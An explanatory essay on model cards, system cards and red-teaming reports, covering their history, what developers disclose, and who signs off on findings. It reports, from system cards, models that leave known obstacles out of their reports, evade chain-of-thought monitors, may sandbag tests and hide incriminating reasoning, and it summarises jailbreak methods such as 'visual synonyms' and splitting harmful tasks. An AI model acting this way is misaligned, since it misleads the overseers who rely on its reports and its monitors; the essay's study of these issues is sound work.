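# Red-Teaming Reports and Model Cards for Generative AI: What They Contain and Who Signs Them Off

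## What are model cards, system cards and red-teaming reports?

Model cards, system cards and red-teaming reports are documents that record what an AI model can do, how it fails and what its developer did about the failures. Most concern generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or code.

A *model card* is a summary that a developer publishes with a model, covering its intended use, test results and limitations. It is mainly for people deciding whether to use the model, such as programmers who want to build a product on it. A *system card*, also written by the developer, is longer and covers the model together with its deployment and *safeguards*. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse or harm, such as refusal training, filters or monitoring. A system card usually includes safety tests, and its readers include researchers and regulators.

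*Red teaming* means deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a model or system fail or cause harm, in order to find weaknesses. A *red-teaming report* records one such exercise: who the testers were, what they attacked, how they worked, what they found and what the developer did about it. The testers usually write it for the staff who can fix the problems, and outsiders may see little of it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that specific examples of harmful behaviour were public for only three.

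Several other documents are closely related to these. An *evaluation report* details how one test or set of tests was run and what it found. The developer or a *third-party evaluator*, such as an outside research group or government institute, writes it for people who want to check the result. In a *risk report*, a developer argues from evidence to an overall judgment of how much risk its models pose, for its own leadership and outside critics. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting; the developer typically writes it for whoever decides on deployment. All of these may be produced under a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on the tests, safeguards and approvals for its most capable models. The framework also sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards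 become mandatory.

Developers use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a policy document from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compared several developers' cards and found that they varied widely in breadth and depth, even where the developers cited the same template.

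### Models and systems

The terms "model card" and "system card" reflect a technical distinction between models and systems. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as the trained algorithm that makes predictions or decisions, and a system as one or more models joined to other components, such as data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. For example, GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which a user types into an interface, software passes the text to a model, and filters and monitoring may act on the input or output.

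The same model can behave very differently in two systems. A consumer chatbot's filter may block a request that gets through when a programmer sends it to the same model by another route. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) gives this as the company's reason for writing about systems, since a product's effects depend on its use, context and access controls as well as on the model. Meta had made a similar case in February 2022, when it published its own system cards. Its example, which NTIA quotes, was an image classifier that might help flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. A card for the classifier alone would leave out that difference.

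### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Every model is tested on the same items, so the scores can be compared. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Red teamers try something, look at the response and change their approach, much as a real attacker would, instead of working through a fixed list. This lets them find problems that nobody had thought to write a test for. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", innocuous descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. Testers of GPT-4o, a later model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without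 being asked.

This freedom makes red-teaming results hard to compare. If testers report ten findings about one model and four about another, the first may simply have had a longer exercise or a better team. A red team that finds nothing also shows little, because it may have looked in the wrong place. Feffer and colleagues note that in one exercise, some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Those testers may not have tried harder kinds of attack.

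Developers use the methods together. Red teamers find a problem, and engineers turn the successful prompts into an automated test that they can run on every later version. The distinction is even less clear when programs do the red teaming, generating thousands of attack prompts and sometimes grading the responses.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A test result also depends on which safeguards were switched on. Testing a model without its safeguards shows roughly what it can do, while testing the full system shows what a user or an attacker can get out of it. The two results can differ widely, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the product.

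Ahmad and colleagues set out four versions that a developer might give to testers:

- An early model with no mitigations (their word for safeguards) shows nascent abilities, but it is awkward to use and may not reveal everything that the finished model can do.
- A model with partial mitigations lets testers check built-in behaviour such as refusals.
- A model with its main model-level and system-level safeguards comes closer to the product, though it may still lack live policy enforcement and the team that detects and responds to abuse.
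- The deployed product gives the truest picture, but only after the public already has access to it.

Frontier safety frameworks commonly require both kinds of test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, describes the usual order. The developer first evaluates capabilities before applying safeguards. It then analyses the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, or writes a safety case, often drawing on red teaming. The results without safeguards still matter after release because safeguards can fail. According to the report, attackers still get around the best safeguards by rewording requests, splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or modifying the model itself.

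### Where the documents came from

The cards began as a response to a different concern, that people were using trained models and the data behind them with almost no information about either. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the datasets used to train and test models should come with a datasheet, as even the simplest electronic components do. A component's datasheet gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper's questions for dataset creators cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers automatically, because they hoped that answering the questions would make creators reconsider what they were doing.

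*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, applied the idea to models. Gebru co-wrote both papers. Model cards were motivated by systems that worked worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and her later research with others showed higher error rates for groups such as darker-skinned women. Buyers of such systems had no document warning them about these problems.

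The remedy was to be a record of one to two pages under nine headings:

1. *Model details*: who built the model, when, which version and what type it is.
2. *Intended use*: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid.
3. *Factors*: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary.
4. *Metrics*: which measures the developer chose, and why.
5. *Evaluation data*: the datasets behind the reported results.
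6. *Training data*: the same for the data the model learned from, where the developer can share it.
7. *Quantitative analyses*: the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
8. *Ethical considerations*: sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them.
9. *Caveats and recommendations*: anything else a user should know, including gaps in the testing.

The breakdown by group was central to the proposal, and the two sample cards show why. One covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which an overall average would have hidden. The other covered a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. Its first version performed poorly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by the fifth version the developers had largely evened out the results. Mitchell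 and colleagues concluded that every new release needs an updated card.

Both samples were programs with one narrow job. A general-purpose language model has no such job, so "intended use" is much harder to fill in. People also worry less about uneven error rates and more about what a determined person might make the model do. Mitchell and colleagues mentioned "adversarial testing", but as a separate transparency tool that could complement the card.

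Red-teaming has a much older history. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) attributes the colour to the Soviet enemy rather than to the Prussian game. Computer security took up the practice in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent teams attack classified systems to find their weak points. In the 1990s companies hired similar groups, called "tiger teams".

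In the tradition that Majumdar and colleagues describe, a red team questions a plan before anyone carries it out, and may ask whether the system is worth building. AI red teams, by contrast, mostly attack models that already exist. Majumdar and colleagues think this neglects much of the purpose of red-teaming, and they want red teams to work at every stage from a system's conception to its retirement. Their criticism is a serious one, but it concerns how companies decide what to build, so a red-teaming report on a finished model can still be good evidence about that model.

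OpenAI brought cards and red teaming together in 2022, when it began using outside red teamers with DALL-E 2 and described their work in that model's system card. The GPT-4 system card, published inside the technical report in March 2023, covered a far more general model and a larger red-teaming effort. OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. The card compares "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safeguards, with "GPT-4-launch", the version OpenAI released. It also reports automated tests of how often the model produced forbidden content, and a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The center concluded that it probably could not yet.

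In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that it had hand-picked the examples to illustrate particular dangers. The company withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety, so the document that set a pattern for safety reporting left out much of what Mitchell and colleagues had wanted under "training data". OpenAI kept to the format later that year for the version of GPT-4 that reads images. Its *GPTV System Card* (2023) again combines expert red teamers' findings with the safeguards that the company added before broad release.

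In October 2023 US President Joe Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Feffer and colleagues object that the definition leaves open who should take part, how they should report what they find and what should happen next.

### What it means to sign off

*Sign-off* is a recorded approval by which a named person or body accepts findings or permits a release. The term covers three separate acts that are often confused with one another.

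Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot and succeeds 12 times. Engineers add a filter, the team repeats the attempts, and 3 succeed.

**Accepting that the report is accurate** means confirming that the 200 attempts took place, that the successes met the agreed definition and that the second round used the version due for release. The head of testing can confirm this, and an outside tester can do so for their own work, but neither is agreeing that 3 successes are tolerable.

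**Accepting the residual risk** means judging that those 3 successes, and whatever the team failed to find, are tolerable given the harm they could lead to. Whoever makes that judgment needs authority over the consequences as well as knowledge of the tests.

**Permitting release** means deciding that the product goes out, to whom and when. An executive may hold back a product because of a legal problem or a security weakness, even if everyone accepts its risk. It is more worrying when an executive permits a release and nobody has explicitly accepted the risk.

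Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the original model card, expected a developer to publish one only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. None of the card's nine headings covers who made that judgment. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and they doubted that standardisation would soon prevent misleading cards.

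Later company policies more often specify who gives approval, but not always what that approval means. NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, sorts models into five risk levels. At the lowest two, engineering teams simply document their evaluation results. At the fourth, a business unit leader must give approval, and at the fifth, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment. It is unclear from the summary whether approving the assessment means finding it sound or accepting the risk it describes.

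The table gives the typical case for each document. None of the decisions in the last column follows automatically from the document beside it.

| Document | Usual author | Main readers | Subject | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Creators of the dataset | People choosing data | One dataset | Whether the data suit a task |
| Model card | Developer | Programmers and customers | One model | Whether the model suits a use |
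| System card | Developer | Users, researchers, regulators | A model with its safeguards and deployment | Whether to rely on the product, and with what precautions |
| Red-teaming report | Red team, internal or external | The developer's safety and product staff | One exercise | What to fix and test again |
| Evaluation report | Developer or third-party evaluator | Safety staff and other researchers | One test or set of tests | Whether a model has reached a capability threshold |
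| Risk report | Developer | Company leadership, regulators, the public | Overall risk from the developer's models | Whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| Safety case | Developer | Company leadership or a regulator | One system in a stated setting | Whether to deploy the system there |

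## What goes into a model card or system card?

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to fill one or two pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages before its section on dangerous capabilities. Safety testing accounts for most of the growth, while training data takes up about one page. About 50 of those first 70 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and how well people can monitor it for misbehaviour.

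OpenAI published that card in September. Its successor, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November and covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The contents are similar, but OpenAI moved the assessment of dangerous capabilities from section 10 to section 2. Readers need both cards because OpenAI reports many of the newer results as changes from GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's card, part by part

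A change log lists later corrections, and a safety overview then gives the points OpenAI considers most important. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the overview's seven points, four of which are unwelcome. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), and adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

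Admissions like these are more credible than good news, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to leave them out. But almost all of them compare one model with another. OpenAI reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects that an equal score may still mean alignment has got worse, because newer models recognise tests more often and face harder situations in use.

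The section on training data has become shorter. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) listed the sources for GPT-5.2: the public internet, partner companies, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information. The section gives no dataset names, quantities or cut-off date, so nobody could use it to check whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data.

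Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI's rules require safeguards even for internal use when a model is as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. In the September card, the company describes encrypting stored copies of the model, monitoring all use in which the model can operate tools, and alerting staff who can halt a job. It also introduced alignment tests that can block internal use, and paused work that did not yet comply. According to Mowshowitz, the internal controls for GPT-6.2 are similar to those on outside use. In the September section, OpenAI describes its controls but gives no count of alerts or halted jobs, so readers can't tell how often staff needed them.

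The preparedness assessment contains the main verdict. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its capability thresholds are High and Critical. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model rated High in self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

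The card groups many of its tests by the threshold they inform and puts "additional informational assessments" under separate headings, so readers can see which results were meant to affect the rating. Turning those results into a rating still takes judgment. Mowshowitz notes that in biology, scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not sure, partly because they may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. If a model can tell that it is being tested, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

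The safeguards section follows from the ratings. It begins with threat modelling, an account of how someone might use the model to cause harm, or how the model might cause harm itself. It then covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, security controls and protections against distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another.

The September card shows what the evidence on robustness looks like. OpenAI attacked the main model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in the product. In one test, attacker programs wrote a fixed set of prompts, and the card reports the share that the model refused, with confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the model could not have learned that attacker's style. In another test, the attacker could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only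 if it withstood every attempt.

These designs are demanding. The comparison with older models is much less informative, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the attackers wrote the fixed prompts specifically to break those models.

Other tests in the same card use other settings. OpenAI ran its benchmark of difficult real conversations without system-level safeguards, but its tests for users under 18 with teenage protections on. It chose the conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent ordinary use.

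The alignment evidence is the most varied. It includes staged situations, such as a broken search tool that tempts the model to pretend it has searched, and evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research (an outside research group). OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the fall could be concealment if the flags depend partly on reading that reasoning.

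### How Anthropic and Google arrange the same material

Anthropic's cards rely more openly on comparison with the company's other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, opens with evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. In the summary, Anthropic argues that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already in general use whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged to be very low. Two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had similarly concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one.

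This saves work and is often reasonable, since a weaker model will usually be less dangerous. But the argument for Opus 5 is only as good as the earlier assessment of Fable 5, which is in a different document. A model can also be weaker "overall" and still be stronger at one dangerous task, so the comparison has to hold in each risk area separately.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. One card can cover both because the underlying abilities are the same, but the card needs to note which form Anthropic tested for every refusal or misuse score.

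Google splits the material between two documents. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a short model card and a separate Frontier Safety Framework report with the detailed results on dangerous capabilities. The card is much closer to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and a programmer choosing a model may well prefer it to a hundred pages on sabotage and bioweapons. But someone who reads only the card sees the safety conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

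### Change logs, addenda and updates

A card can change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates. It corrected scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original run. It renamed and rewrote a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart from it. It also added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, which considerably weakens what a reader may conclude from the results.

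Anthropic's change logs often quote the old and new wording, which makes the corrections easier to judge. Some are trivial, such as two in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that lower a score from 70.7% to 70.6% and change "model card" to "system card". Another edit narrowed a commitment from "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said was the wording of the original commitment. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes, so the model could work for much longer than the card originally stated.

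By contrast, OpenAI's entry on HealthBench records that the values changed but doesn't give the old ones. Anyone who had quoted the old values would need a saved copy to see how far off they were.

Developers also have to decide whether each new variant deserves its own card. The list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page suggests no simple rule. ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-6 Cyber have their own cards, but GPT-Rosalind-6, a specialised model for the life sciences, has only an addendum. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is still substantial. Its contents include eight tests of biological and chemical risk, sections on the other two tracked categories, and a scheme that ties access to trust in the user.

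GPT-6.1 Terra is a more typical case. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, repeats most of the parent card's headings, including those on difficult prompts, users under 18, jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment. It adds a mental-health benchmark that the parent's health section lacks. It leaves out the section on internal deployment, which the parent places between training data and model safety.

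Terra therefore got its own tests, but OpenAI had updated some of the alignment tests in September. It left the original results in the body of the Astra card and put GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers have to check which version of a test each score comes from before concluding that one model is safer than the other.

Documentation for a single model can also be spread across several documents. OpenAI first described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September in an appendix to the Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported new safety results on 7 October, and OpenAI published a further addendum for Luna on 29 October. Sometimes a later document explicitly relies on earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that its safety measures for GPT-5.2 were largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so readers need all three documents for a full account.

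A model can change while its name stays the same, which leaves its published card out of date. On 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the safety results for that change, came out on 27 October, so for more than three weeks people were using a model that the published card did not describe. The change was apparently an improvement, with 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses by OpenAI's count, but a change for the worse could go undocumented in the same way. A card can also omit a variant, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did by covering the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

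### Cards for open-weight models

OpenAI can publish an addendum when it changes ChatGPT. The developer of an *open-weight* model has much less control, because it releases the trained parameters for anyone to download, alter and pass on. Developers share most of these models on the website Hugging Face, where a card is a text file stored with the model, with a block of machine-readable details at the top. The standard template includes sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave them out.

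Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two of the models had a card. The cards included safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%), an explicit licence for 425 (85.0%) and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for only 106 (21.2%).

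The 75.2% figure is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords, some of which are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risk, so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" could be counted in both categories without discussing safety. Those are the two most common categories in the results, with 288 and 256 models. Harmful bias, which has more specific keywords, comes third with 183.

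The survey is more convincing on what explains the differences. A model's popularity had almost no relationship with how much its card covered, so user demand does not seem to be pushing developers towards better cards. Coverage depended instead on the developer. Meta and Google tended to include much more safety language than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

Chae and colleagues find two main weaknesses in the cards. Safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without an account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. The cards also rarely explain which other models were used in a model's development. A developer may train a model on text generated by another company's model, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up refusal habits, biases and blind spots from these other models, and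 someone who builds on it cannot tell where they came from. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem".

Licences also create a legal problem that better cards cannot fix. More than 60% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which let people use the model for almost anything and may override any list of forbidden uses the developer publishes. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards do not mention it and the licences are mostly permissive. Chae and colleagues therefore want licences rewritten to include use policies, as well as a new kind of card.

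### The proposed Safety Card

Their template, the Safety Card, would sit alongside a model's licence and use policy. After an opening statement of scope, it has eight parts.

| Part | Main fields |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity and deployment | Version, type of model, access to tools, parameter count, band of training compute, intended and discouraged uses |
| 2. Heritage | Base models, merging with other models, upstream models and how they influenced this one, synthetic data, copyright checks |
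| 3. Alignment and safety tuning | Each training stage, whether people or an AI gave the feedback, who did the red teaming and whether the developer acted on the findings |
| 4. Observed safety behaviour | Responses to direct, reworded, role-play and multi-turn requests for harm, jailbreaks, medical and legal advice, self-harm, child safety, bias, ease of removing safeguards |
| 5. Safety benchmarks (optional) | Scores, methods, whether others can reproduce them |
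| 6. Limitations and gaps | Known failures, untested areas, "known unknowns" |
| 7. Notice on derivative models | What makers of altered versions should test again and document |
| 8. Related documents | Use policy, licence, technical report, and whether they agree with one another |

The case for such a card rests on a difference between open and closed models. When OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra without its outer safeguards, it can point to the product's classifiers as a further defence. An open-weight developer cannot count on anyone running a classifier, and a user with modest skills may be able to train the refusals away. In Part 4, the developer reports whether it has tried this and how much effort it took. I think this is the template's best feature, because it concerns the model as released and also helps predict what will happen to it afterwards.

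 The answer would tell a hospital or a small software company whether it needs defences of its own.

The heritage fields would also help people trace which models may have inherited a flaw discovered in a widely copied model. But the developers with the most to disclose have the strongest reason to withhold it. Closed-model companies try to prevent unauthorised distillation, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2, and a developer who had done it anyway would be admitting it in writing. The template allows "unknown" as an answer about synthetic data, which is fair to developers who cannot tell but also lets others avoid disclosing what they know.

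The field in Part 4 that asks for the most effective method of bypassing the model's safety training could do harm. For a closed model, the developer can fix a weakness before describing it. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a detailed answer would give instructions for misuse. Chae and colleagues respond to four objections in their paper, but not to this one. Publishing how much effort the bypass takes, and sharing the method only with people who need it, would keep most of the benefit.

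They address the objection that developers will describe their own models too favourably. They answer that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, the use policy and the licence have to agree. This is not very persuasive, since the same developer usually writes or chooses all three. Their other suggestions, outside audits and checks by the hosting platform, would help more.

Another objection is the burden of long model cards. Chae and colleagues accept that long mandatory disclosures often fail to inform consumers, but argue that the readers of model cards are technically capable. Their argument addresses the difficulty of reading a card better than the difficulty of filling one in. The template has dozens of fields, and many altered models come from individuals or small teams who could not run half of the tests. The paper recommends that they at least spot-check the most important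 safety scenarios, which is realistic but would miss a lot.

The hardest problem is keeping the card accurate after the first release. The template's notice limits its claims to one specific version of the model and states that anyone who alters the model must update or replace the card, but the original developer has no practical way to enforce this. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is unlikely to document it, and someone careless may reuse the old card unchanged for an altered model that nobody has tested. Hugging Face and similar sites are better placed to act. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could automatically carry heritage information over to altered models, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether better documentation reduces misuse, and propose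 comparing misuse rates across models with more and less complete documents.

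## What should a red-teaming report contain?

A system card may cover months of red teaming in a few pages. The report behind it has to be more exact, because engineers use it to fix failures and managers use it to decide whether the fixes are good enough. The table lists what a full report would contain, roughly in the order the work happens.

| Item | What to record | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
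| 1. Purpose and threat model | Which harm the exercise concerns, who might cause it, and with what skill and resources | Whether the exercise addresses the risk in question |
| 2. Version and safeguards | Exact model version, its standing instructions, and which filters and monitors were on | Whether the results apply to the product due for release |
| 3. Access | Chat window, programming interface or the model's own parameters; dates and limits on use | Whether a real attacker could do more than the testers |
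| 4. Testers | Number, expertise, languages, ties to the developer, pay and hours | How much comfort to take if they found little |
| 5. Classes of attack | General types, such as role play or long conversations, and the effort spent on each | Which defences to improve |
| 6. Success and judging | The rule for a success, who applied it and how they settled disagreements | Whether to accept the findings as accurate |
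| 7. Findings by severity | Each failure, how bad it is and how easily testers could repeat it | What to fix first, and what should hold up release |
| 8. Fixes and retests | What changed, who changed it, and how old and new attacks fared afterwards | Whether to close a finding |
| 9. Untested areas | Harms, languages, features and attacks that the team left out, and why | Whether to commission more testing |
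| 10. Residual risk | What still works, what the team may have missed, and what harm could follow | Whether to accept the risk |
| 11. Distribution and approval | Who receives which version; who confirmed the findings and who accepted the risk | What to publish, and who answers for it later |

Much else in the report depends on the threat model in the first row. A few testers using a chat window for an afternoon can show what a casual user might get out of a chatbot, but they can show little about what a group with programmers and months of time might get.

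Testers' hours and pay matter most when they find little. If four specialists spend three weeks on a model and find nothing, that is somewhat reassuring, much more so than if forty volunteers find nothing in an hour each. Pay also affects what people look for, since a tester who earns a bonus for each success has a reason to repeat an easy attack.

The rule for judging an attack successful needs the most care when people disagree about what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red teaming and similar attacks by the kind of risk they examined. Of these, 69 covered only "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, whose definition or seriousness people dispute. Another 19 covered only "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which are unacceptable in any context. A tester who finds a leak can produce the leaked record, but the number of offensive jokes counted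 as successes depends on the judge, so the report should include the judge's instructions.

The last two rows keep apart the different kinds of sign-off, which a single signature at the end of a report would not distinguish.

### What six early exercises disclosed

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues looked for many of these items in six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its early language model Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. They relied on public reports and news stories, so a detail they could not find may still have been in a company's private files.

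Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from the Claude 1 exercise. OpenAI and DeepMind published some examples of harmful behaviour, and the organisers of the other three exercises withheld theirs as too sensitive.

Organisers usually disclosed some costs for crowdsourced testers, such as an hourly rate, but developers did not disclose what their expert teams cost. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises involved six or seven months of testing before release. At DEF CON, 2,244 people held over 17,000 conversations with eight models in two and a half days, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. That is roughly eight conversations each, which suits a broad search for common failures better than a sustained attack on one defence.

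All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. A good fix is often a better response than cancellation, but Feffer and colleagues found that developers often left out the details of their fixes and had no standard way to report improvement, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the fixes had worked. They warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". They also doubt that an internal team, given its conflicting interests, would ever recommend blocking a release, while outside testers who might recommend it often lack the power to enforce it. It would help if reports included the testers' own recommendation, even when managers had rejected it.

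In response, they propose a bank of questions for each stage of an exercise:

- **Before:** What version is the team testing, with which guardrails? What is the threat model, and why does this weakness matter more than others? How much risk is acceptable? What would count as success, and could someone else reproduce the exercise? Who is on the team, and what are they likely to miss?
- **During:** How much time and computing power do the testers have, and does this resemble what a real adversary would have? What instructions, access, methods and automated tools do they get?
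- **After:** Who may read the results, and when? What justifies any withholding or delay? What did the exercise cost, and did it meet its criteria? What are the fixes, who is responsible for them and how will anyone check that they work?

The question about acceptable risk is especially useful because it comes first. People who have just measured a 2% failure rate can easily persuade themselves that 2% is tolerable. The bank has a gap at the end, where it covers who will carry out the fixes but not who accepts the remaining risk.

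Feffer and colleagues also suggest a shorter minimum for every report, covering the resources used, how well the test met its original goals, the resulting fixes and other evaluations of the same model. This minimum does not include which safeguards were on during the test, though the other items are hard to interpret without that information.

### Singapore's report, item by item

The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) is a fairly full public account of one red-teaming exercise. The authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran the exercise in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI models.

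IMDA had two clear aims: to get a first measure of how far language models repeat cultural stereotypes from nine Asian countries, in English and in regional languages, and to collect data for building benchmarks. Unusually, the threat model has no attacker. IMDA told testers to write as ordinary users would, so the harm is a biased answer to someone who may not have been looking for one.

The testers worked on four models: AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya 23-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The report should have listed these versions more consistently. The testers' guide, which IMDA reprints as an appendix, lists Aya Expanse-8B and Llama 3.2-1B in place of the last two, and only a footnote explains that IMDA had used those models for its research on language support. The two Llama models differ about seventyfold in size, so anyone who missed the footnote would badly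 misread the results. IMDA also doesn't describe the safeguards on each model, although the exercise set out to test them.

Testers used a chat window on a website, where code names hid the models' identities. They could send at most three prompts per scoring attempt. The limit made the data easier to turn into benchmarks, but it kept testers from finding failures that emerge only in long conversations.

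IMDA names the 54 in-person participants and describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Another 308 people took part online. The in-person group produced 1,335 successes in half a day, which IMDA gives as about 30 each. That implies about 45 testers. The other nine may have been the annotators who judged the answers, one for each country, but IMDA does not explain the difference. It also does not mention pay. It does publish the scoring system, which gave three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three, plus bonuses for variety.

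The description of the attacks is useful without being dangerous. Testers set up everyday scenarios or asked a model to fill in blanks. Flattering questions worked particularly well. For example, testers got biased answers by asking which South Korean province had the prettiest people.

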